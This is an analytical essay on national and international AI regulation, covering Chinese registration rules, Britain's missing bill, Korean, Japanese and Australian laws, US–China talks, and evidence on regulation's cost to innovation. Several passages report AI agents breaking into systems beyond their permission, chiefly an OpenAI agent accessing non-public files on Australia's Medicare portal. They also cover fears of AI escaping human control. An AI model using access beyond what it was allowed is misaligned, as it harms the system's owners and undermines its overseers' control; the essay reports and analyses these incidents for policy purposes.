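China regulates AI through a series of narrow rules, most of them from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online censorship. The main ones are:

- **Algorithm filing (March 2022):** A company whose recommendation algorithm could sway public opinion must file details of it with the CAC within ten working days of launching the service. Rules on deepfakes extended this duty to software that generates content in January 2023.
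- **Generative AI measures (August 2023):** Companies are responsible for what their public services generate, and must keep out banned content such as calls to overthrow the state. Services that could sway public opinion need a security assessment.
- **Content labels (September 2025):** AI-generated content that could mislead people needs a visible or audible label, and files need a hidden one in their metadata. Online platforms have to check for the hidden labels.

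The CAC published its first draft of the generative AI measures in April 2023, clearly in response to ChatGPT. The draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version only requires them to take effective steps to improve the data, and it exempts models that they don't offer to the public in China. The Chinese government softened its rules to avoid holding back its own industry, even though it faces few legal limits on its power.

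In practice, a company can't launch a public chatbot in China until the CAC has registered the model behind it. The process works roughly as follows, with figures from a technical standard of 2024:

1. The company's staff inspect at least 4,000 samples of the training data and must find at least 96% of them acceptable.
2. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. In a sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
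3. The company tests refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it isn't supposed to answer, but no more than 5% of a separate set that it should answer, which includes questions about Chinese politics and history.
4. The CAC's provincial office does its own tests and sends the application to the national office.
5. The CAC adds the service to a public list, and the company displays its registration number.

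By the end of March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had registered 346 generative AI services. A company that builds a product on a registered model can use a simpler local procedure.

This is closer to licensing than anything the United States or the EU applies to AI models, but the requirement depends on public influence, not capability. A developer doesn't have to register a model that is extremely good at hacking if it only uses the model internally, but it does have to register a mediocre chatbot with a large audience. The 31 risks include political subversion, discrimination, stolen trade secrets and invasions of privacy.

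Registration also does little about models that have already spread, because the CAC can suspend a service in China but can't recall a file that people abroad have downloaded. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that they defend this partly by arguing that security teams can inspect and modify the models.

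Still, China would have a head start if it decided to regulate dangerous capabilities. The CAC could add hacking or biological weapons to the tests without a new law, and it already has offices that run them. Congress would have to set up most of this from scratch.

### Chinese concern about losing control

On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said it would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and promised safety standards covering AI systems from development to use. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes that China still has no unified national law on AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, included an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025, so the new promise is fairly weak evidence that a law is close.

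Thirteen days later, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose aims conflict with what people want, and that humanity might not survive it, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language about existential risk. But the essay doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

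China's latest AI safety framework warns that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend" (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). The framework is guidance for companies and regulators, and breaking it carries no penalty of its own. A new article in China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions monitoring AI risks, but it mostly describes what the state will do and gives frontier developers no specific duties.

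Chinese companies seem less alarmed. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) "a very plain idea". To him, these companies seem to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If so, Chinese officials hear fewer warnings from their industry than American officials do, which makes the *Qiushi* essay more remarkable and a strict law somewhat less likely.

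As of early December, concern about advanced AI had appeared in authoritative Chinese documents, but China had not turned it into a binding duty on frontier developers. China responded quickly to ChatGPT, so such a duty may not take long. That response, in 2023, however, extended a system of content control that the CAC already ran and cared about a great deal. A rule against dangerous capabilities would constrain companies that the government wants to catch up with American ones.

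### Britain's missing bill

Britain's Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government repeated the promise in a weaker form that July. More than two years later, and after a change of prime minister, the government has not introduced a bill.

What Britain has is the AI Security Institute (AISI), whose more than 100 technical specialists test frontier models, often before release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by members of Parliament, praises its work but stresses that it depends on voluntary cooperation. AISI can't compel a company to:

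- hand over a new model before release
- disclose an incident
- act on AISI's findings when the company's own assessment is more favorable

The committee lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to halt a release and too little protection for whistleblowers.

Ministers have given several reasons for not legislating. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, argued at Labour's conference in the autumn that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He said he wasn't going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who thinks this overstates the law. Owners can sue a developer for training on unlicensed material, but the training is unlikely to be a crime. A developer can also train abroad. When Getty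 Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Copyright law also doesn't stop a model trained abroad, for example in California, from attacking a hospital or other target in Britain.

More than 70 members of both houses of the UK Parliament have asked for a ban on superintelligence, but the government rejected a ban as the wrong approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

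The government did respond to the summer's incidents with money and plans. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament on September 7, the minister announced £115 million for biosecurity and for a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. He also said that existing security practices and proper monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". On that view, developers had been careless in using the safeguards they already had, which is a reason for better practice but could equally be a reason to make good practice compulsory.

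In October the government went a little further. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to require reports of serious AI incidents and near misses. The bill's main duties fall on essential services such as hospitals and power companies, and on data centers and IT providers, which would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. This would help Britain recover from an attack by an AI agent, but the victims would do most of the work, not the agent's developer. According to Narayan's own statement, the organizations affected over the summer had all met their countries' cybersecurity standards, which is a reason to doubt that the bill's duties are enough.

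In a speech that month, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister compared AISI to Britain's first factory inspectors. He said that laws protecting child workers achieved little until Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He is right that laws need experts to enforce them, but the factory inspectors could also enter mills without the owner's permission and punish violations. AISI has about 100 experts but neither of these powers.

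The government's language was much more urgent by November 30, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He cited a letter from AISI, which believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that AISI saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work for much more capable systems. Burnham also said that AI had probably assisted a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most British benefits.

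He responded with a cabinet committee on AI, more money for testing and cyber defense, and four principles that he wants other countries to adopt. Khan (2026) notes in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that the government still hadn't committed to new AI laws.

Britain's example counts against the view that governments fail to regulate AI because they don't understand the danger. Its government is probably the best informed in the world about that danger, and its own experts have warned it plainly. The better explanation may be that AISI depends on AI companies' goodwill, and ministers fear a bill could make the companies less cooperative. Another explanation is that most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and the committee describes them as beyond Britain's legal reach. That is only partly convincing, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and the EU regulates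 foreign developers as a condition of selling there.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's binding law took effect on January 22, 2026, three weeks after California's. Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. A government decree adds conditions about how advanced and how risky the system is, so these duties don't apply to every system above the compute threshold.

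The penalties are small. The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation, and can fine it up to 30 million won, or about $20,000, if it ignores the order. California's maximum fine is 50 times as high. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Parliament passed the law in December 2024, after several years of work on earlier bills. One of its main purposes was to promote the Korean AI industry.

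Japan's AI law, passed in May 2025, has no special rules for the largest models and no fines. Companies must cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate when AI violates people's rights, then offer guidance or publicize what they found. This may work better in Japan than elsewhere, because large Japanese companies often follow official guidance that isn't legally binding, though an American developer with few staff in Tokyo has less reason to follow it. Japan doesn't regulate frontier AI if regulation means a legal duty with a penalty for breach.

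### Australia after the Medicare breach

In December 2025 Australia also decided against special AI laws. It dropped a plan for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI and chose to rely on existing laws and a new safety institute. Nine months later the government learned that an American company's AI agent had broken into a government website.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It accessed "public and non-public files", according to iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The government may have caused some of the delay itself. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails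 and texts that show delays and worries among officials in Canberra.

In early October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to a parliamentary committee and described new internal safeguards, as White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. On November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, without publishing the review's findings. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), they include two possible changes to the law:

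- **Incident reporting:** The government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behavior as well as cyberattacks by agents.
- **A "failure to prevent" offence:** The government should develop options for making it a crime to fail to prevent certain harms.

The second idea would address a gap in hacking laws, which usually require intent. OpenAI said the incident was unintentional. Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery, under which a company is guilty if its employee or agent pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Under a version for AI, prosecutors wouldn't have to prove what anyone at OpenAI intended. But a court would have to decide which precautions are adequate for a frontier developer, and nobody has agreed on those.

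Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". New laws could start in 2027.

This is the clearest case so far of a warning shot changing a national government's position on AI. The incident did little harm and involved no new capability that Australians could see, yet the government reversed its position within about two months of learning of it. The government was also under pressure from an existing argument about data centers, which the breach intensified, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). But the review's subject and recommendations follow the incident so closely that it is hard to attribute them to anything else.

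The most developed proposal is an Australian reporting rule. It addresses the delay that embarrassed the government, which learned three months late that an agent had got into the portal, much as the Chernobyl conventions addressed Soviet silence about the accident. The rule would not have kept the agent out. So far there is only a plan to consider such a rule, and Australian companies and American officials will have time to object before Parliament votes on one.

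Enforcement would depend partly on OpenAI's cooperation. Australia can fine a company that does business there, but OpenAI's logs and engineers are in California. A company also can't meet a reporting deadline if it hasn't noticed what its agent did.

### What the United States and China agreed

The Medicare breach was easy to raise with Washington because the two countries are allies. An American AI agent in a Chinese government system, or a Chinese agent in an American one, could look like a deliberate attack. The American and Chinese governments began to address this risk in September 2026, when the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents after a summit with China, as Axios reported.

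Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on November 19. What came out of the meeting depends on which account one reads:

| Point | Source | Detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Joint guardrails" for AI | Trump, speaking the next day | None given |
| Humans stay involved in military decisions | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, speaking to reporters | In no written statement released after the talks, according to Voice of America |
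| AI stays "always under human control" | China's written account | A general principle |

The two governments were more precise in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both sides included this in their written accounts. Bessent's version covers far more military decisions, but China hasn't put it in writing. If the two sides later disagree about what their leaders promised, they will have no shared text to consult.

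The military promise would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether a person approved its target. An officer who approves every suggestion from a computer within two seconds is also technically involved in the decision, while exercising little judgment. Limits on training would be somewhat easier to check, because frontier training needs large numbers of advanced chips and a lot of electricity, but neither government has agreed to inspections of its data centers.

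The incident channel is more practical because it doesn't require either side to trust the other's promises. One government could use it to explain that an intrusion was an accident, and the other could compare the explanation with its own evidence. But a government can refuse to answer. China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. A government also can't explain an intrusion it doesn't know about, and in June neither the American nor the Australian government seems to have known what OpenAI's agent was doing.

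Thorbecke argues that companies and researchers in the two countries should also have direct channels for sharing safety information. This makes sense because they will usually learn of an incident first. These channels would be hard to arrange while each government treats AI research as a matter of national security. An American engineer who described a flaw to a Chinese competitor, for example, might be breaking export law.

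### The India summit, the UN and the G20

Agreements among more countries have generally required even less of developers. India hosted the next AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, including China and the United States, although the United States had refused to sign the one in Paris. The declaration is voluntary and is mainly about spreading the benefits of AI through skills, access and economic growth. Frontier companies also made commitments there about sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages, but neither the declaration nor these commitments limit what a company may build.

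In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual meeting, both limited to non-military AI. The panel's 40 scientists summarize the evidence on AI every year but may not recommend particular policies. The meeting brings together governments, companies and civil society, and the first is planned for Geneva in July 2026. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States among the two opponents. The panel has no right to enter a laboratory or see an unreleased model, but it could still be useful because governments that distrust American or Chinese companies may believe it.

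The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU all signed it, but it binds only those that ratify it. The treaty protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, exempts national security, and lets each country choose how to apply it to private companies. It has no court or inspectors to enforce it.

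Burnham hopes to get further through the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. He calls the proposed agreement the "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out its four principles:

1. People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
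4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The leaders' summit isn't until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait that long to act. AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Britain is offering other countries AISI's help with testing.

The G20 is a sensible choice because the United States and China both belong to it, and because its leaders backed the Basel III rules for banks and the Financial Stability Board after the financial crisis. The G20 couldn't enforce the Basel rules itself, but its members had bank regulators with the legal power to apply them at home. Most members have no such regulator for frontier AI, and Britain would be asking the others to adopt standards that it can't currently impose on Google DeepMind.

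## What regulation costs innovation, and what it can add

Fear of holding back innovation has weakened AI rules in many places. China softened its chatbot measures before they took effect, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses, and Speaker Mike Johnson warned that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. The fear is partly justified, but how much a rule slows innovation depends heavily on the kind of rule.

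| How a rule can slow innovation | Rules most likely to do it |
| --- | --- |
| Compliance costs | Disclosure, incident reporting, audits |
| Delayed releases | Government testing, licensing, halt orders |
| Uncertainty | Vague duties, liability, orders to single companies |
| Barriers to small companies | Any rule with a high fixed cost and no size threshold |
| Fewer open-weight models | Liability, licensing, duties to shut down or recall a model |
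| Work moving abroad | Strict rules that depend on where a company trains its models |

The frontier AI laws are too new for anyone to have properly measured their effect on innovation, so the best evidence comes from older rules in other fields.

### French companies with 49 employees

A French company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used this threshold to study how regulation affects patenting. They found that the share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees, which suggests that some companies avoid growing.

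Companies near the limit might differ from others for unrelated reasons, so as a stronger test, the economists looked at what happened when demand rose in a company's export markets. Companies normally respond by innovating more, but those just below the limit responded much less.

From these results they estimated that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, which lowers annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss comes from larger companies innovating less once the rules apply to them.

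The loss was confined to small improvements. Radical inventions, which the economists identified from later citations or the novelty of the patent's text, didn't decline. They argue that a company willing to cross the limit wants to end up well past it. The finding is mildly encouraging for frontier AI, but the economists studied labor rules, and a law aimed at the most novel models could affect radical innovation directly.

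Studies of labor rules have also found opposite effects on innovation. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of multinational companies in which job protection reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation, the reverse of their own result. They cite another that found more innovation in American states that made it harder to fire people, perhaps because employees take more risks when their employer can't easily dismiss them.

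### What a privacy law did to apps and investment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a closer comparison because it regulates digital products and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. It became enforceable on May 25, 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the law drove out about a third of them and that the arrival of new apps fell by half.

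Those numbers are probably too high. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that the study had no control group and that Google had begun purging outdated and low-quality apps at about the same time. Over 116,000 apps disappeared in one day, more than a month before the law applied. Apple's App Store, which had always removed old apps, saw no similar drop, although the law covered it too. A purge of old apps doesn't explain the fall in new ones, but Google had also tightened its reviews and changed its search results. The law did make apps less intrusive, which was one of its aims, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*.

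The evidence on investment is better because it includes a comparison group. Jia, Jin and Wagman compared monthly venture deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports that EU deals fell by 26.1% relative to American ones after the law took effect, and by about 30% for companies less than three years old. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) also compared industries that rely heavily on data with those that don't, so a general slump in European investment couldn't produce the result. In the data-reliant European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no EU investors fell by 19.2%.

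These effects are large, though a missing deal is not the same as a missing invention. They are a better guide to the effects of the AI Act's rules on hiring and credit software than to those of a frontier law like California's SB 53. The privacy law applies to almost every company that handles Europeans' personal data, including tiny ones, while SB 53 places its full duties on a few very large companies.

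### Compliance costs as a share of spending

The Commerce Department estimated that Biden's proposed reporting rule would take the covered companies a combined 5,000 hours a year, or an average of about 333 hours each if there were 15 companies. Trade groups called the estimate much too low, and one technology executive put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company.

Official estimates of this kind are often unreliable. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, describes a federal review that found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. He instead asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers, and their first-year estimates for the reporting rule ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), he used a similar method on the June 2025 version of New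 York's RAISE Act, which still required outside audits, and got estimates of 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in later years. These figures are chatbots' guesses, and their wide ranges show how uncertain the compliance burden is, but they give a sense of scale.

Taking the highest estimate and paying for every hour at $100.61, a lawyer's wage in one of California's official assessments, the first year would cost:

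2,810 × $100.61 ≈ $283,000

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that training programs for this year's frontier models cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The table compares a developer that spends $500 million on one model with a start-up that spends $4 million a year in total.

| Company | Spending | Compliance cost | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | $500 million | $283,000 | 0.06% |
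| Start-up | $4 million | $283,000 | 7.1% |

If the estimate were ten times too low, the frontier developer would still spend only 0.6%, but the start-up would spend 71% and have to close.

That start-up is hypothetical, because the bill covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train. The example illustrates why lawmakers use thresholds, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes as a standard way to spare smaller companies and protect innovation. A threshold could discourage growth, as the French one does, but a company approaching $500 million in revenue would be foolish to turn away customers to save $283,000.

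People quote much higher figures for the AI Act. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) mentions up to €400,000 for some systems, or as much as 17% of development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17% to a 2021 study by Laurer and co-authors, where it was the upper limit for high-risk systems at companies that did not already follow any of the required practices. The study also came out before the Act had any rules for general-purpose models, so the figure can't be used to estimate what OpenAI or Google spends on compliance.

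Small European companies that make high-risk products have more to complain about, since no revenue threshold exempts them. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites an estimate from the German AI Association, which lobbies for such companies, that compliance costs €300,000 a year, about two-thirds of it for certification. That would be 10% of the budget of a hiring-software company that spends €3 million a year. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) explains that the EU has responded by postponing these rules and planning a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out products, with priority access for small companies.

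### Delay and uncertainty cost more than paperwork

Suppose a new model would bring its developer an extra $2 billion a year until the next model replaces it. If a government review delays the release by 30 days and the next model still arrives on schedule, the developer loses about $164 million, or 580 times the compliance cost above. The loss would be smaller if customers waited for the release, and close to zero if the review ran alongside the company's own final tests.

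The 1962 American drug law is probably the longest-running test of what licensing does to innovation. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that it had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Some of the missing drugs were presumably useless, which the law was meant to keep out, and the decline had begun before 1962. But later researchers found that new drugs had become harder to develop in the United States than in Britain, which suggests that the law caused part of the decline. A frontier AI license would have the same weakness, because officials would be blamed for approving a dangerous model, while few people would notice the benefits lost when a good model arrived a year late.

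Uncertainty can do harm even when the rule is mild. In June 2026 the White House restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI within two weeks of each other, without a settled procedure. Some in the industry began to miss Biden's approach, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, whose members include leading AI companies, said there was a "real need for a formal process". Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, said the government had caused "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". Any such moratorium was short, because the restrictions on both companies had ended by the second week of July.

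European companies have complained about uncertainty too. Under the Commission's original plan for delaying the high-risk rules, their start date would have depended on a later Commission decision. The German AI Association (2026) welcomed the relief but objected that companies couldn't plan around a date they didn't know. The final version has fixed dates.

### Open-weight models and companies that leave

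A developer that publishes a model's weights can't shut down or recall the copies people download, or monitor how they use them. A law that requires a kill switch for every copy would therefore in effect ban open-weight models, and making developers liable for whatever strangers do with a model could have nearly the same result. But publishing a safety framework is no harder for an open developer than for a closed one.

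Campaigners don't always make this distinction. The AI Alliance, a group of more than 190 companies, universities and other organizations, warned that the RAISE Act would "deter open source" in New York. That worry made sense for the June 2025 bill, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. It is much less convincing for the final law, which mostly requires disclosure and reporting.

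Losing open-weight models would hurt companies, which can adapt them and run them on their own computers. In July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on one leaderboard and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability, anyone may be able to download a model with the same ability a few months later.

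American rules on open-weight models would also leave Chinese ones available. Chow (2026) reports in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that Washington is considering whether to restrict Chinese models in the United States. Restricting them would protect American developers from competition but hurt American start-ups that build on cheap Chinese models.

There is little evidence that safety rules drive AI developers abroad. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* raises the possibility that companies will leave California because of SB 53. But moving to New York or Illinois would achieve almost nothing, because both states have similar laws. The EU's rules apply to any company that sells in the EU, wherever it is based.

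Companies are more likely to withhold a product from a country than to move their researchers out of it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) warns that overly strict rules in Britain could deny people there the benefits of AI without making the world much safer. Investors can move money more easily than companies can move laboratories, and American investors have pulled back from European data companies.

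### What rules can add

*From Turing to Tomorrow* also argues that most of the economic gains from AI will come from using it, and that customers may capture more of the value than developers. If so, a rule that slows developers slightly but makes hospitals and banks more willing to use their models could increase growth. A hospital can't easily judge whether a model is safe. Without an outside check, it may avoid all models, so developers gain little by being careful.

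This is a sensible theory, but the evidence for it in AI is thin. The polls that show support for safety rules don't show whether people would use AI more if the rules existed. The Oxford researchers note that app downloads rose by about 16% in the year the European privacy law took effect. This is some evidence that the law didn't cripple the market, though smartphone use was growing anyway and most of the downloads were outside Europe.

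The evidence that clear rules settle expectations is slightly better. European venture deals fell most in the first six months after the privacy law began to apply, as one would expect if investors were waiting to see how authorities would enforce it. The data end after 11 months, so the study can't show whether deals recovered.

The strongest argument for early rules is that they could prevent an accident that would lead to harsher rules. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors within months and set a deadline for closing the rest. The accident revived an earlier German government's plan to phase out nuclear power. Something similar may be happening in Australia, where the rules the government planned after the Medicare breach would also affect OpenAI's competitors.

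Companies have some reason to prevent such accidents on their own, but not enough. Suppose five developers would each lose $1 billion in a crackdown on the whole industry, and each could reduce the chance of a crackdown by one percentage point by spending $15 million on precautions. A developer acting alone would save itself only $10 million on average, so it wouldn't spend the money, even though the five together would save $50 million. All five would be better off under a rule that required the precautions.

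This argument works only if the required precautions are effective. If Britain's AI minister is right about the summer's break-ins, a rule enforcing existing security practices would have prevented them. Requiring only paperwork would have cost money without stopping the agents.

### The argument from competition with China

When DeepSeek released R1, President Trump voiced the same concern about China as Johnson. RANE said the release limits of June 2026 threatened to slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the assumption behind such claims, that safety oversight causes so much friction that a country must give it up to stay competitive.

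The United States has more room to slow down the further ahead it is, but estimates of its lead vary widely. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. After Kimi K3 came out, people in Washington began to talk about a lead of weeks. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the performance gap had fallen to 6% in June, from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, the state newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

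In early December the gap between American and Chinese models looked wide again. Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first in the latest scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis with 65, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked twelfth with 47.

China seemed to fall further behind in two months than it really did, because Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October to include more real software engineering, scientific work and unpublished questions. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth under the old version. The new index is probably more informative, because developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen. Its result is consistent with an earlier joint test by the British and American institutes. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly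 below the newest frontier models at hacking, the ability that had worried Washington most.

The June limits can't have caused the Chinese advances of that summer. Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases, and it announced Kimi K3 on July 16, about five weeks after the order against Anthropic. The limits had also ended by then. After August, American companies released new models under the government's voluntary review, and by December they had a clear lead on the new index. This doesn't prove the review was harmless, since they might have been further ahead without it.

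Other American policies probably affected the race more. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Some arithmetic shows which rules the argument from competition really counts against. Suppose the American lead is seven months and Chinese progress doesn't depend on American models:

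- **A 30-day review of every release** reduces the lead in public models to six months. The loss happens only once, because the company keeps working on its next model during the review.
- **A rule that slows research by 5.7%**, the French estimate, costs about 0.7 months of progress a year. The lead would last about ten years.
- **A six-month moratorium** uses up most of the lead immediately.

Johnson's argument is therefore strong against a moratorium that only the United States observes, but weak against incident reports and audits. The SAFE AI Act's limits on the pace of capability growth could have effects closer to those of a moratorium or to those of reports and audits, depending on how strictly CAISI set them.

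But Chinese progress depends partly on American models, because Chinese developers can train on their answers. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important question is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. If American companies released models later, Chinese developers would have to wait longer to copy them, so the lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay, though nobody knows how much less. Both writers want American companies to slow down, so they have a reason to hope the effect is large.

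### Do large companies want rules that shut out rivals?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Critics of frontier AI laws suspect OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting regulation for this reason. Such laws could plausibly keep competitors out, because a fixed cost that is trivial for a large company can ruin a small one. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage judged even the code's most intensive requirements mostly feasible for big companies.

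Most of the lobbying fits poorly with the theory that large companies support regulation to burden smaller rivals. OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, and Meta refused to sign the EU's code. One industry campaign group spent at least $300,000 in 2025 fighting AI regulation in New York, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. A company that wanted to burden smaller rivals would also ask for low thresholds, so that the rules covered them. But California raised its revenue threshold under pressure from the bill's opponents, and New York later adopted the same one. Lower fines don't keep start-ups out of the market either, and New York cut its maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

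There is more evidence that companies use their influence to weaken rules, as Anthropic's draft federal bill suggests. However, OpenAI's request in August for stricter monitoring rules in California could be a sincere response to its agents' break-ins, an attempt to repair its reputation or a way to impose costs on others. One request isn't enough evidence to tell which.

The White House's testing framework carries the greatest risk of shutting out rivals, because its text is secret. A start-up can read SB 53, check whether it is above the law's threshold and ask legislators to change it, but it can't do any of this with the framework.

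## Whether rules can arrive in time

The strongest version of the claim that AGI will force governments to act is true only if officials can enforce a well-designed rule before the danger arrives. General rules that bind frontier developers have so far taken one to five years, and AI systems have changed a great deal in much less time.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why governments so often act too late. A government can easily control a new technology, because few people depend on it and few companies profit from it, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, the technology has become part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive.

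Cars were one of his examples. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from unpaved roads. By the time people understood the effects of traffic and exhaust fumes, whole cities depended on cars.

Both halves of the dilemma are visible in AI law. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which hardly anyone outside the field had used at the time. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) give another example of acting on poor information, California's vetoed bill SB 1047, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Five months after legislators passed it, DeepSeek released R1, whose base model reportedly cost far less than that to train. Winter and Bullock conclude that the threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months, which goes too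 far because the leading American models still cost far more than $100 million. But the bill would have missed a model close to the frontier, and legislators would have had to pass another bill to fix that.

Governments have also found AI companies harder to control as the industry has grown. France, for example, has defended Mistral, and the industry has spent money on American elections.

### How long rules have taken

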